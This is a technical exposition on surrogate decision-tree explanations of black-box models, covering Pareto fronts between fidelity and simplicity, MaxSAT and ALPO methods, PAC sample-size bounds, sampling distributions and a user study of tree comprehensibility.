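Torfah and colleagues illustrate the choice with three explanations of the runway monitor. They rescale the explainability score, which rewards unused splits and favoured features, to run from 0 to 1.

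| Explanation | Fidelity | Explainability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simplest | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| The runway tree with position and time | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Most faithful | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The runway tree has 4 points less fidelity than the most faithful explanation, but its score is 0.18 higher. The simplest explanation loses another 29 points of fidelity and adds only 0.06 to the score. Most people who saw all three would pick the runway tree, but someone who saw only the most faithful one couldn't know that a much simpler explanation was nearly as faithful.

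### Pareto-optimal trees

One tree dominates another if it is at least as good on both fidelity and explainability and better on one of them. A tree is Pareto-optimal if no permitted tree dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of score pairs that Pareto-optimal trees achieve. The three runway explanations are on the front. A tree with fidelity 0.88 and explainability 0.80 would not be on it, because the runway tree scores higher on both.

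The front is useful because users don't have to state their preferences in advance. Suppose a user scores each tree with a formula that combines fidelity and explainability, where more of either always raises the score. *Parameterized Algorithms for Computing Pareto Sets* (2025) notes that some Pareto-optimal solution then has the highest score. A complete front therefore contains a best choice for every such user.

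If the explainability score depends only on the number of splits, the Pareto front for trees with at most B splits has at most one point for each size from 0 to B, so a person can look through all of it when B is small. In general, a front can have exponentially many points in the worst case, which is too many to inspect.

### What a penalty misses

It might seem that one could trace the front by running a penalty method repeatedly with different penalties. This can miss trees. Suppose that the best trees with zero, one, two and three splits make 40, 28, 25 and 10 errors in imitating the black box. Adding a penalty for each split gives these totals:

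| Splits | Errors | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 15 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 28 | 33 | 38 | 43 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 |

The three-split tree has the lowest total at a penalty of 5, the one-split tree at 10 and the single leaf at 15. No penalty selects the two-split tree, though a cap of two splits does. With a penalty of $p$, the two-split tree beats the one-split tree only if $25 + 2p < 28 + p$, which requires $p < 3$, and it beats the three-split tree only if $25 + 2p < 10 + 3p$, which requires $p > 15$.

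The problem arises because the second split removes only 3 errors and the third removes 15. Any penalty low enough to make the second split worthwhile makes the third worthwhile too. This often happens with models that combine features. In the exclusive-or example, the best trees with zero to three splits make 100, 80, 50 and 0 errors on 200 inputs, so each split removes more errors than the one before. The three-split tree is best when the penalty is below 33⅓ errors per split, and the single leaf is best when it is higher. The one- and two-split trees are also Pareto-optimal, but no penalty makes either one the best choice.

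The two-split tree is the best one available if the explanation can't have more than two splits, for instance because it has to fit on a form. Without such a limit, a three-split tree is often the better choice, since anyone who can read two questions can probably read three.

The three runway explanations don't have this problem. When only these three are compared on fidelity plus λ times explainability, the most faithful explanation scores highest for λ below about 0.22, the simplest for λ above about 4.8, and the runway tree in between. Torfah and colleagues say that a tool with a single objective can find only one of the three, which is true of a single run. Repeated runs with different weights could find all three, but the user couldn't tell whether other trees were still missing.

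A more elaborate formula can reach trees that a constant penalty misses. Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*, extract rules from collections of trees and score each set of rules by

$$\epsilon \times \text{fidelity} + \frac{1-\epsilon}{1 + e^{5(L/(mn) - 1)}},$$

where $L$ is the total number of conditions in the rules, $m$ the number of classes, $n$ the number of features, and ε the importance of fidelity. The second term hardly changes while $L$ is small, then drops steeply around $L = mn$, so it works somewhat like a cap with soft edges. With two classes and eight features, the drop is centred on 16 conditions. The method still returns a single explanation, and the user has to choose ε before seeing any. It also looks inside the model it explains, and its search, which adjusts four filtering settings by trial, doesn't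 prove that the result has the highest score.

### Hard and soft clauses

Torfah and colleagues compute the complete front with a weighted MaxSAT solver. The problem is written as a set of clauses over true-or-false variables. Each clause lists conditions and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. Some clauses are hard, and the rest are soft and have weights. The solver looks for the assignment that satisfies every hard clause and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft clauses.

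To describe an explanation with up to seven nodes, they use four kinds of variable:

- Node $i$ tests feature function $p$.
- Branch $c$ of node $i$ leads to node or leaf $j$.
- From node $i$, sampled input $s$ ends up with the black box's output.
- Some path from the top reaches node $i$.

The hard clauses ensure that the variables describe a valid explanation. For example, the clause "node 1 doesn't test time, or node 1 doesn't test position" stops node 1 from having two tests. Others send each branch to exactly one leaf or higher-numbered node, which rules out loops.

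The soft clauses encode the user's preferences. Each sampled input has one, satisfied if the explanation gives the same output as the black box. Each node has one, satisfied if the node is unused. Each combination of a node and a feature function also has one, with a higher weight for favoured features. With 333 sampled inputs, seven nodes and three feature functions, the runway monitor example has 333 + 7 + 21 = 361 soft clauses.

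The solver's answer is always Pareto-optimal, because an explanation that dominated it would have a higher total weight. But each run finds only one point on the trade-off, and adding up weights is equivalent to setting a penalty. To find the other points, Torfah and colleagues run the solver again with limits on the explainability score.

### Dividing the remaining region

Each Pareto-optimal point that the solver finds divides the possible pairs of fidelity and explainability scores into four regions. No explanation can score higher on both measures, because the point is Pareto-optimal, and explanations that score lower on both can be ignored, because the point is better. That leaves two regions to search, one with higher fidelity and lower explainability and the other with the reverse. The program searches each region in the same way, dividing it again whenever it finds another point.

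The example with 40, 28, 25 and 10 errors shows how this recovers the missing tree. Suppose the sample has 100 inputs, so the best trees match the black box on 60, 72, 75 and 90 of them. The cap is three splits, and each unused split counts as 10 matches.

1. With no limits, the totals are 90, 92, 85 and 90, so the solver returns the one-split tree.
2. The program then asks for a tree with three unused splits. The only candidates are single leaves, and the best has 60 matches.
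3. It asks for a tree with at most one unused split. The totals are 85 for two splits and 90 for three, so the solver returns the three-split tree.
4. Between the one-split and three-split trees, only one score is left: exactly one unused split. The solver returns the two-split tree, with 75 matches.

In the last step, all the candidates have the same explainability, so the penalty has no effect and the solver ranks them by fidelity alone. The program keeps the new tree only if it has more matches than the one-split tree, which has 72. Otherwise, the one-split tree would dominate it.

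The limits are extra hard clauses that add up all the explainability weights in binary and compare the total with the bounds. Limits on fidelity would also work, but there are far more sampled inputs than nodes, so the clauses for that sum would be much larger. The explainability score has finitely many values and every step removes at least one, so the program always finishes with the whole front. If several explanations have the same pair of scores, it returns only one.

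After seeing one explanation, the user can also ask for a simpler or more faithful one, and the program then needs to search only that part of the trade-off.

*MOSS* (2025) uses a related scheme to compute a front between accuracy and stability for sets of rules. It sets a threshold on one objective, maximises the other, and relaxes the threshold step by step. Each step can reuse earlier work because every solution that satisfies a strict threshold also satisfies a looser one. For trees, this would mean raising the cap by one split at a time and starting each search from the best smaller tree.

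### Three models and seven nodes

Torfah and colleagues tested the method on the runway monitor and on their loan and theorem-prover networks. They allowed seven nodes and ran each case with a smaller and a larger sample. The times are for finding one explanation, on a four-core computer with 8 GB of memory:

| Black box | Feature functions | Sampled inputs | Pareto-optimal points | Median time | Longest time |
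|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Theorem prover | 6 | 338 | 4 | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| Theorem prover | 6 | 703 | 3 | 3.6 s | 18 s |
| Runway monitor | 3 | 333 | 7 | 5.7 s | 389 s |
| Runway monitor | 3 | 555 | 5 | 11 s | 617 s |
| Loans | 4 | 365 | 7 | 9.0 s | 388 s |
| Loans | 4 | 608 | 4 | 18 s | 1,299 s |

The fronts are short enough for a person to look through. Most points took seconds to compute, but one of the loan explanations took nearly 22 minutes. The solver took under a second to establish that a region held no explanation.

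All three fronts were shorter with the larger sample. In a sample of 333, one extra match is enough to put an explanation on the front, although it raises fidelity by only 0.3 percentage points. Some explanations may therefore be on the front by chance and drop off with more data. With only one run at each sample size, it's hard to be sure.

Torfah and colleagues also ran MinDS, a program that finds optimal decision sets while penalizing their size, to see whether the uneven running times were peculiar to their own method. They tried 15 penalties, and MinDS's times were just as uneven, with one run on the monitor taking 758 seconds. Some of its results were equivalent to points on the front, but some points on the front matched none of its results. This is consistent with the argument about penalties but doesn't prove it, because a decision set and a decision diagram of similar size can express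 different rules.

The explanations in these experiments are decision diagrams, which include trees but also allow branches to share nodes. The best diagram at any given score is therefore at least as faithful as the best tree, so someone who wants a tree can't read its fidelity directly off the diagram front. Exact tree programs use a recurrence that solves each side of a split separately. That recurrence doesn't work for diagrams, because when both sides can use the same node, the best choice for one depends on the other.

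### ALPO: search first, check afterwards

Joshi and colleagues designed ALPO to handle more features and to have a result ready whenever the user stops it. The program spends half its time searching for good trees and the other half trying to prove that they are good. It considers only trees, not diagrams.

The search treats building a tree with the grammar as a single-player game in which each move fills one empty node. The game ends when no empty nodes remain. Only finished trees receive a reward, which is a pair of numbers, the tree's fidelity and its explainability score.

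ALPO plays this game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that learns which moves are promising by playing many games. (The "tree" in the name is the record of moves tried so far, not the decision tree.) Each round has four steps:

1. Follow the moves that have led to the best results until reaching an unfinished tree with an untried move.
2. Make one of the untried moves.
3. Finish the tree with random moves.
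4. Measure the finished tree and use the result to update the record of every move that led to it.

At first the program considers only a few moves from each position, and it allows more as it returns to that position.

Results with two rewards have no obvious ranking, so the search compares them by hypervolume, the area that a set of points covers on a plot of fidelity against explainability. Each point covers the rectangle between itself and the origin. The simplest and the most faithful runway explanations together cover an area of 0.814, and adding the runway tree increases it to 0.866. A tree that an existing point dominates adds no area, so the search also subtracts a measure of how far a result falls short of the front, to distinguish moves that nearly reach it from moves that fall far short.

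ALPO treats choosing a label as a move, just like choosing a split, which seems wasteful. The 7,872 labelled runway trees with two splits use only 26 arrangements of splits. A search that chose only the splits, then gave each leaf the black box's most common output there, would have far fewer games to play.

### Local Pareto-optimality

The search doesn't prove that the trees it finds are locally Pareto-optimal, so ALPO next passes each candidate tree to a satisfiability solver. The solver looks for a tree that dominates the candidate but is better by no more than a set margin. If it finds one, that tree replaces the candidate and the check starts again. If the solver proves that no such tree exists, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal.

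Formally, let $\delta_c$ be the margin for fidelity and $\delta_e$ the margin for the explainability score. A tree $T$ is locally Pareto-optimal if no permitted tree $T'$ dominates it while satisfying

$$\mathrm{fid}(T') \le \mathrm{fid}(T) + \delta_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad E(T') \le E(T) + \delta_e.$$

Every Pareto-optimal tree satisfies this definition, but other trees can too. Oddly, a slightly better tree disqualifies a candidate but a much better one doesn't.

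Joshi and colleagues set $\delta_c$ to ten sampled inputs, about 2 percentage points of fidelity, and $\delta_e$ to 5. In three of their four main benchmarks, every feature has a weight of 3 and trees are capped at five splits. The explainability score is then 20 minus the number of splits, so it ranges only from 15 to 19. Because a margin of 5 covers that whole range, the check is local only in fidelity. If a tree passes, no other permitted tree is at least as simple and matches the black box on up to ten more sampled inputs. The runway benchmark has unequal weights and scores from 7 to 24, so $\delta_e$ does exclude some trees from the comparison there.

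A candidate tree can pass the fidelity check with an obviously wrong leaf label. Suppose it labels a leaf "alert" although the monitor outputs "no alert" for 20 of the 26 inputs that reach that leaf. Correcting the label would gain 14 matches, which puts the corrected tree outside the margin of ten. If no other tree lies inside the margin, the candidate passes. Relabelling every leaf with the monitor's majority output before the check would remove this particular flaw.

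However, labels can also extend the reach of the check. Suppose a candidate matches 380 of 500 inputs, and another tree of the same size matches 450. The better tree is well outside the margin of ten, but the solver can assign any labels to its leaves, including wrong ones. If changing the labels of two leaves loses 12 and 48 matches, the relabelled tree has 390 and falls just within the margin. The solver can find this tree, ALPO then adopts it, and the next check starts from there. A tree with many leaves has many such relabelled versions, so the check will often detect a much better tree through one of them. The guarantee is therefore probably stronger in practice than its definition suggests, although nobody can rely on this in a particular case.

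### How ALPO performed

Joshi and colleagues restricted Synplicate, Torfah and colleagues' program, to trees and compared it with ALPO. Each program had 20 minutes per benchmark on a laptop-class processor and could use at most five splits.

Synplicate finished within the limit on the runway monitor and the balance scale, so their true fronts are known. The two fronts have 12 points in total, and ALPO's search found eight of them before any checking. On the runway monitor, all but one of the trees from the search were Pareto-optimal. The exception had a fidelity of 0.916, and the solver replaced it with a Pareto-optimal tree that had the same score and a fidelity of 0.918, a difference of one input in a sample of about 435.

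Synplicate found no Pareto-optimal tree in 20 minutes on either Car Evaluation, a dataset about how acceptable cars are to buyers, or Yeast, a dataset about where proteins are located in a cell. ALPO returned at least four trees for each dataset and proved that two of them were locally Pareto-optimal. Because scores in these benchmarks depend only on the number of splits, a front can contain at most five trees that don't dominate one another, so four is close to the maximum. But without the true front, we can't tell how far below the best fidelity those trees are.

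With a time limit of 5 minutes instead of 20, ALPO confirmed fewer trees, but it still confirmed some for each of the four benchmarks. Synplicate found one point for the balance scale and none for Car Evaluation or Yeast.

The neural networks in these tests were tiny, with four hidden layers of seven neurons each. If a car's six features are entered as six numbers, such a network has about 250 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 160,000 in the loan network that Torfah and colleagues explained. A network's size hardly affects the search, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. But a small network can represent only fairly simple functions, so these results are weak evidence of how faithful a five-split tree can be to a large network.

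### Exact fronts for trees

For trees, exact programs can compute the whole front between size and fidelity more directly. The recurrence they use to find the best tree under a size cap also finds the fewest errors for every number of splits up to that cap.

ALPO's harder benchmarks look well suited to this. The set of inputs that reaches a node depends only on which features the path has tested and which branch it took at each. In Car Evaluation, three features have four branches and three have three. Each feature is either untested or fixed to one of its branches, so there are at most 5³ × 4³ = 8,000 sets to solve. Yeast has eight three-way features, so it has at most 4⁸ = 65,536 sets. Solving them for every budget up to five splits takes fewer than 16 million additions in total, which a laptop can do in seconds. This would give the exact front on the sample without needing local guarantees.

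Joshi and colleagues compare ALPO only with Synplicate, so their results show that ALPO is faster than one exact method, but not that exact methods in general are impractical. Unequal weights would make little difference to this, because the explainability score is a sum over the splits and the recurrence can keep track of it. ALPO has a clearer advantage when the score isn't such a sum, such as when a user wants to limit the number of different features in the tree. If the left side already uses blood pressure, using it on the right doesn't add to the count, so the two sides can't be solved separately. ALPO's search and its solver can handle a score like this.

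*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) uses such a recurrence to compute exact fronts for black-box classifiers. Its trees sort people whom the classifier has turned down into groups and give each group one piece of advice, such as "increase your income by one band", rather than imitating the classifier. The two objectives are the effort the advice requires and the share of people for whom it fails to change the outcome.

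Their program, SOGAR, computes a whole front for each part of the data instead of a single number. Suppose that the left side of a split has two undominated subtrees, with (effort, failures) values of (2, 3) and (5, 0), and the right side has two with (1, 4) and (4, 1). Adding every left pair to every right pair gives (3, 7), (6, 4), (6, 4) and (9, 1). The program removes the duplicate and keeps the other three pairs because none dominates another. It can discard any dominated subtree, because replacing that subtree with the one that dominates it would improve the whole tree.

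SOGAR runs on STreeD. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) describes the STreeD framework and the conditions under which objectives allow this kind of combination. The framework as published handles only two-way splits.

Chatzis and colleagues computed complete fronts for trees of depth three in 26 to 42 seconds on 1,000 credit records and in 13 to 21 minutes on census data covering about 50,000 people. They also tested trees on new data, using records of employees who had left or stayed. The trees' scores on held-out people were close to their scores on the training data, on average 0.04 apart on the plot.

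In one experiment, a classifier that predicts high incomes from census data gave an unfavourable output to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR found 4,142 Pareto-optimal trees for these people, and in 96.4% of them women had a worse combined score for effort and failure than men. The gap was smallest near the ends of the front. Two competing methods each return a single solution, near the end where advice rarely fails but takes a lot of effort, so an auditor who used either one would have underestimated the disparity.

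The front of 4,142 trees is too long to read in full because effort can take almost any value. A front between fidelity and the number of splits stays short, so it seems better for someone who wants to read every tree on it.

### Cheaper approximations

Computing the exact trade-off requires a search over all permitted trees. It takes less computation to grow one large surrogate tree and prune it optimally to each smaller size. Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited*, study how hard this pruning is for two kinds of cut.

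Subtree replacement turns a split and everything below it into a leaf. A recurrence gives the best way to remove exactly $k$ splits by comparing, at each node, the total error of every way to divide the $k$ removals between the two sides. This is fast even for large trees. Subtree raising deletes a split and one of its sides, then moves the other side up into its place. Finding the best combination of these moves is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on all large trees.

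The exclusive-or example shows why raising can be worth the trouble. Replacement can't remove the irrelevant $x_3$ from the top of the greedy seven-split tree without removing everything else. But each branch of $x_3$ contains a complete three-split tree for the exclusive-or. Raising either one removes $x_3$ and leaves a perfect tree.

Harviainen and colleagues computed the full trade-off between the number of splits removed and the number of errors on standard benchmark data, and found that the usual pruning heuristics came very close to the optimum. The experiments were preliminary and used true labels, but they suggest that when a pruned surrogate is much worse than the best tree of its size, the problem is usually the tree it was pruned from, and more careful pruning will help little.

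Evolutionary search keeps a population of trees, so it doesn't depend on a single starting tree. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) describes a method by Evans and colleagues that repeatedly recombines and alters surrogate trees, favouring those that imitate the black box well with few splits. Their trees did about as well as other extracted models, including rule lists and ordinary decision trees, and were much less complex. The method can't certify that any of its trees is Pareto-optimal, even locally, but a solver could check its results as it does the output of ALPO's search.

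## How many samples does it take to trust the measured fidelity?

Every search described so far scores trees on a finite sample of queries and keeps the one with the highest score. That score tends to overstate the tree's fidelity, because the tree may have won partly because it happened to match the model on the sampled inputs. Suppose we score 1,000 trees on 100 queries, and each tree matches the model on exactly 80% of all inputs. If the scores varied independently, the best would typically be about 92%. With only 10 trees, it would be about 86%, and with 1,000 trees but 10,000 queries, about 81%.

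Real candidates overlap a great deal, so their scores rise and fall together, which weakens the effect. But it never goes away, and a more thorough search makes it worse. A node budget limits it by reducing the number of candidates.

### Two bounds

Let H be the set of permitted trees, |H| the number of trees in it, and m the number of queries, drawn independently from one distribution. The user chooses ε, the most by which the selected tree's fidelity may fall short of the best permitted tree's, and δ, the allowed probability of drawing a sample for which this guarantee fails.

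Suppose first that some tree in H matches the model exactly. The search then finds a tree with no errors on the sample, and the only danger is that a bad tree has none either. A tree that disagrees with the model on more than a share ε of inputs gets through m queries without an error with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most |H| such trees, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This is no more than δ if

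$$m \ge \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

If no tree need match exactly, one error no longer rules a tree out, and the search has to compare frequencies. The sample must then measure every tree's fidelity to within ε/2, so that the winner can be overrated by at most ε/2 and the true best underrated by at most ε/2. A standard inequality for averages, Hoeffding's, gives

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

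Halving ε doubles the first number and quadruples the second. The number of trees matters much less, because it appears only inside a logarithm. Here are the sample sizes for ε = δ = 0.05 with 100 yes-or-no features and two output labels:

| Splits | Labelled trees | Exact match assumed | No such assumption |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 400 | 180 | 7,700 |
| 3 | 80 million | 420 | 17,500 |
| 5 | 27 trillion | 680 | 27,700 |
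| 15 | 6 × 10⁴¹ | 1,990 | 80,000 |

Going from one split to fifteen multiplies the number of trees by more than 10³⁹ but the number of queries by only about ten. Both bounds also hold for a greedily grown tree, because they limit how misleading the sample can be about any tree in H. But H must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Someone who tries a budget of three, dislikes the result and moves to five has searched the larger class.

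### The runway monitor

Torfah and colleagues state both bounds and use the first. For the runway monitor, they drew 333 samples with ε = δ = 0.05. Working backwards from the bound, that number implies a class of about 840,000 explanations. Without the exact-match assumption, a class of that size would need about 13,900 samples, roughly 42 times as many.

The assumption that one of the permitted explanations matches the monitor exactly is false here. Such an explanation would agree with the monitor on every sampled input and score 1.00, but the most faithful explanation scored 0.94. Because the solver proves that no permitted explanation does better on the sample, even one disagreement is enough to refute the assumption.

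An explanation is unlikely to match the black-box monitor exactly, even though both are decision trees. The monitor has more than 800 nodes and the explanations have at most seven, with cut points that the user chose, so an exact match would require nearly all of the monitor's nodes to be redundant. Assuming an exact match is fair when there is independent reason to think that the model follows a short rule over the supplied features, for example when someone is trying to recover a lost flowchart. For a neural network and a tight cap, the assumption will almost always be false.

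The class also seems to contain more than 840,000 functions. An explanation that tests clouds at the top and position under each of the six cloud types uses seven nodes, and it can assign "alert" or "no alert" freely to 24 combinations. This arrangement alone gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different functions, for which the first bound requires 393 samples. But the features distinguish only 72 kinds of input, so no class built from them has more than 2⁷² functions, and about 1,060 samples (or 42,900 without the assumption) are enough for a diagram of any size.

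If no explanation matches the black-box model exactly, 333 samples guarantee only that the selected explanation is at most 32 percentage points less faithful than the best one. This comes from solving the second bound for ε, which gives 0.32 for a class of 840,000. The real shortfall is probably much smaller, but the bound does not support an error margin of 5 points.

Torfah and colleagues had a practical reason to keep the sample small, because the formula they give the solver grows in proportion to the sample size. Programs that merge identical rows don't have this problem.

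### Best on the sample, best for the model

Joshi and colleagues don't assume an exact match in their experiments with ALPO, so they accept a much looser tolerance, ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1.

The solver's improvement from 0.916 to 0.918 on the runway benchmark, one input in about 435, is real on the sample. But the guarantee allows a selected tree to be 25 points worse than the best, over a hundred times that gain. Even the margin of ten inputs in the solver's check, or 0.023, is far inside the tolerance. Bringing ε down to 0.023 would take about 51,000 queries for a class of the size that 435 samples imply, and bringing it down to 0.002 would take almost 7 million. (The implied size, about 40,000 trees, again looks too low. Five splits on these features give at least 2.8 million different functions, which calls for at least 571 samples.)

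Choosing between two particular trees takes fewer queries if they are all spent on inputs where the trees' outputs differ. The trees can differ in fidelity only on those inputs, and anyone can find them by reading the trees. Suppose that two trees for the monitor give different outputs on 4% of inputs. The monitor has only two labels, so exactly one tree matches it on each of these inputs. If the second tree matches on 55% of 500 fresh queries drawn from that 4%, its fidelity is higher by 0.04 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.4 percentage points, give or take 0.35. If the same 500 queries were spread over all inputs, only about 20 would fall where the trees disagree.

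A small ε doesn't make a tree faithful, either. Torfah and colleagues point out that a near-optimal explanation may be far from the black box, depending on the class of explanations. On the balance scale, the best tree with five splits on the raw inputs in thirds agrees with the law of the lever in 72.5% of cases, and a million queries would measure that figure very precisely without improving it.

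### Allowing a few errors

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, give a bound for trees that make a few errors on the sample. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees of this kind: δ accounts for "probably" and ε for "approximately". Let k be the number of disagreements allowed. They ask for at least k/ε samples and

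$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left[\ln\frac{|H|\,(k+1)\,\epsilon^{1-k}}{\delta} + k\right] + k.$$

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every tree in H that disagrees with the model on at most k of the m inputs has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. This bounds fidelity itself, while the bound for inexact matches only compares the selected tree with the best one available.

The theorem still assumes that some tree in the class matches the black box exactly, but this assumption is hardly necessary. The proof is based on how likely a low-fidelity tree is to make as few errors as were observed, which doesn't depend on whether a perfect tree exists. The same reasoning gives a guarantee for the runway experiment. An explanation that matches the black box on 94% of 333 inputs makes about 20 errors. With a class of 840,000 trees and δ = 0.05, a direct binomial calculation gives a guaranteed fidelity of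 about 0.84.

The version of the formula that Ozaki and colleagues published in the 2025 AAAI proceedings left out the number of ways to choose which inputs the tree gets wrong. For three splits and ten errors, it gave 235 samples, and the revised version gives 277. The revised proof still has a gap. It requires m to exceed an expression that grows with m, then puts the smallest allowed value of m into that expression, which makes the requirement too weak. With k = 0, the formula gives 124 samples, fewer than the standard bound of 132. The sample sizes in the experiments still seem to be safe. With 277 samples, the binomial calculation gives a chance of failure below 0.1%, while δ allows 10%.

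### Trees from language models

Ozaki and colleagues applied the bound to the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, four older language models that fill in a missing word. Following a 2023 study by Blum and colleagues, they examined only how each model chooses between "she" and "he" at the start of one sentence pattern, which says that a person was born in a certain period and place and has a certain occupation. With 5 periods, 9 places and 8 occupations, there are 360 possible sentences, described by 22 yes-or-no features.

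The program TREPAC calculates the sample size from the bound, queries the model on that many sentences, and grows a tree greedily. It stops when the tree makes at most k errors, when it reaches the size limit, or when no leaf has enough errors to be worth splitting. The guarantee applies only if the tree makes at most k errors, so k and the size limit have to be chosen together. Reaching 5 errors for all four models took 10 splits, and reaching zero took 18.

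The trees used occupation more than anything else. Among the most frequent rules, "nurse, therefore she" accounted for half, and rules giving "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers accounted for another 46%. This agrees with what Blum and colleagues had found by extracting logical rules from the same models.

The case is particularly useful because the fidelity on all 360 sentences can be computed and compared with the fidelity on the sample. These are averages for trees with a limit of ten splits and samples of 409, where ε = 0.2 promises a fidelity of at least 80%:

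| Model | On the sample | On all 360 sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT base | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| BERT large | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 98.7% | 97.3% |

All four trees did much better than the guarantee, but their true error rates were higher than those measured on the sample. For RoBERTa base, the true rate was nearly three times the measured one.

Even the right-hand column overstates fidelity on unseen sentences, because it includes sentences used to fit the tree. If TREPAC draws 409 sentences evenly from 360, with repeats, its sample contains about 245 different sentences and leaves out about 115. The RoBERTa base tree got about 20 of the 360 wrong, and only about 5 of those can have been in the sample. Its fidelity on the unseen sentences was therefore roughly 87%.

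This task doesn't need a sampling bound. Querying all 360 sentences once takes less time than querying the 409 samples the bound requires, and it gives the exact fidelity, with no ε or δ. The bound is useful when there are too many inputs to list.

### A guarantee for one distribution

All these bounds assume that the sample comes from the same distribution of inputs that the claim is about. In the language-model study, each sentence counts equally, so an industrialist born in Oceania before 1875 matters as much as a singer born in North America after 1970. The 94.4% would be different for the mixture of people in an actual collection of biographies, and it doesn't apply to sentences of another form.

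A made-up runway example shows how much the choice of sampling method can matter. The inputs fall into four groups, and a tree's fidelity to the monitor differs between them. Real traffic happens to include no planes that start far out after noon. Synthetic sampling draws time and position independently, each with its real frequency, and uniform sampling gives each group the same share.

| Group | Fidelity in the group | Real traffic | Synthetic | Uniform |
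|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Morning, near | 98% | 50% | 56% | 25% |
| Morning, far | 95% | 30% | 24% | 25% |
| Later, near | 95% | 20% | 14% | 25% |
| Later, far | 40% | 0% | 6% | 25% |
| Overall fidelity | | 96.5% | 93.4% | 82.0% |

The tree and the monitor are the same in all three columns. More samples would only make each of the three figures more precise.

Real data are the right choice for a claim about how the model behaves in its present use. They can't be used to measure fidelity on the last group, which matters if the airport changes its schedule. Synthetic inputs reach that group, but they can also include combinations that never occur, as when TREPAN queried its networks about implausible telephone faults. Uniform sampling covers everything and is often the only option without data, but its weights are arbitrary. Sampling evenly by distance in metres gives a different answer from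 sampling evenly by branch. It therefore seems best to report fidelity for each group as well as overall, so that readers can reweight the groups for their own traffic without new queries.

If a share s of the input distribution moves between groups, and the distribution within each group stays the same, fidelity changes by at most s. In the example, going from real traffic to uniform sampling moves 30% of the inputs, and fidelity falls by 14.5 points.

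These bounds don't directly apply to methods that generate extra queries for particular nodes, such as active sampling, because the pooled queries no longer come from the distribution that the fidelity claim is about. Ozaki and colleagues leave the analysis of this case to future work.

### Testing one finished tree

Someone who only wants to know how faithful a finished tree is can avoid most of this. They draw n new inputs from the distribution they care about, query the model, and count the matches. The search never saw these inputs, so the tree can't have been chosen to suit them, and the number of candidate trees drops out of the calculation. If the share of matches is $\hat p$, an approximate 95% interval for the fidelity is

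$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

If the tree matches the model on 900 of 1,000 new queries, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.1% to 91.9% for fidelity. The approximation is poor when there are very few disagreements. If there are none in n queries, the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 matches in 300 queries support a fidelity of at least 99%.

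Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval but doesn't rely on an approximation. For 1,000 queries and δ = 0.05, the interval is 4.3 points either way. Measuring one tree to within 2.5 points takes about 2,950 queries by this method, while measuring every explanation in the runway class that precisely at once takes 13,900. The extra queries are needed to know that no other permitted explanation is much better, which a test of one tree can't show.

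The new sample stays fair only as long as nobody uses it to choose a tree. A user who tests a tree, changes it and tests it again on the same inputs gradually fits the tree to those inputs. Comparing a short list fixed in advance, however, widens the margin of error only slightly. For the seven Pareto-optimal explanations of the runway monitor, dividing δ by seven means the same 1,000 queries measure all seven to within 5.3 points, instead of 4.3 for a single explanation.

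## How should the limit on size be chosen?

Held-out queries show how faithful the best tree of each size is. Choosing a size also requires knowing how much effort each extra split adds for the reader, which can't be measured by querying the model. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) argues for controlled experiments with people to find out which limits on complexity make explanations easier to use.

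### What slows readers down

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied the shape of a tree and timed people using it. To keep the subject easy, their 11 trees sorted animals into seven classes by features such as feathers and number of legs. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7. The 69 participants were students and researchers in computing. All of them did the first task below, and 52 finished all 98 survey questions.

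| Task | Correct answers | Mean time per answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find the class of a given animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which features would have to change to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a general statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find what is unusual about a minority within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question had the strongest influence. In the first task, going one level deeper made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons that kept the number of leaves and branches the same. Adding leaves elsewhere in the tree had a weaker effect, and almost none if the answer was near the top. This makes sense because someone who looks up one animal needs to read only one path.

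The number of leaves mattered more in the last two tasks, where people had to look at more of the tree, and most when they judged the tree as a whole. Across the 11 trees, the average difficulty rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the total number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. Over 90% of participants found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10.

Participants also compared a nine-leaf tree with two-way splits to a nine-leaf version with three-way splits. The first has eight splits and the second has four, but halving the number of splits did not make the tree easier for people in general. 42% of participants saw little or no difference, and the others divided about equally between the two trees. When features have different numbers of branches, it therefore seems better to limit leaves than splits. With two-way splits only, the two limits are equivalent.

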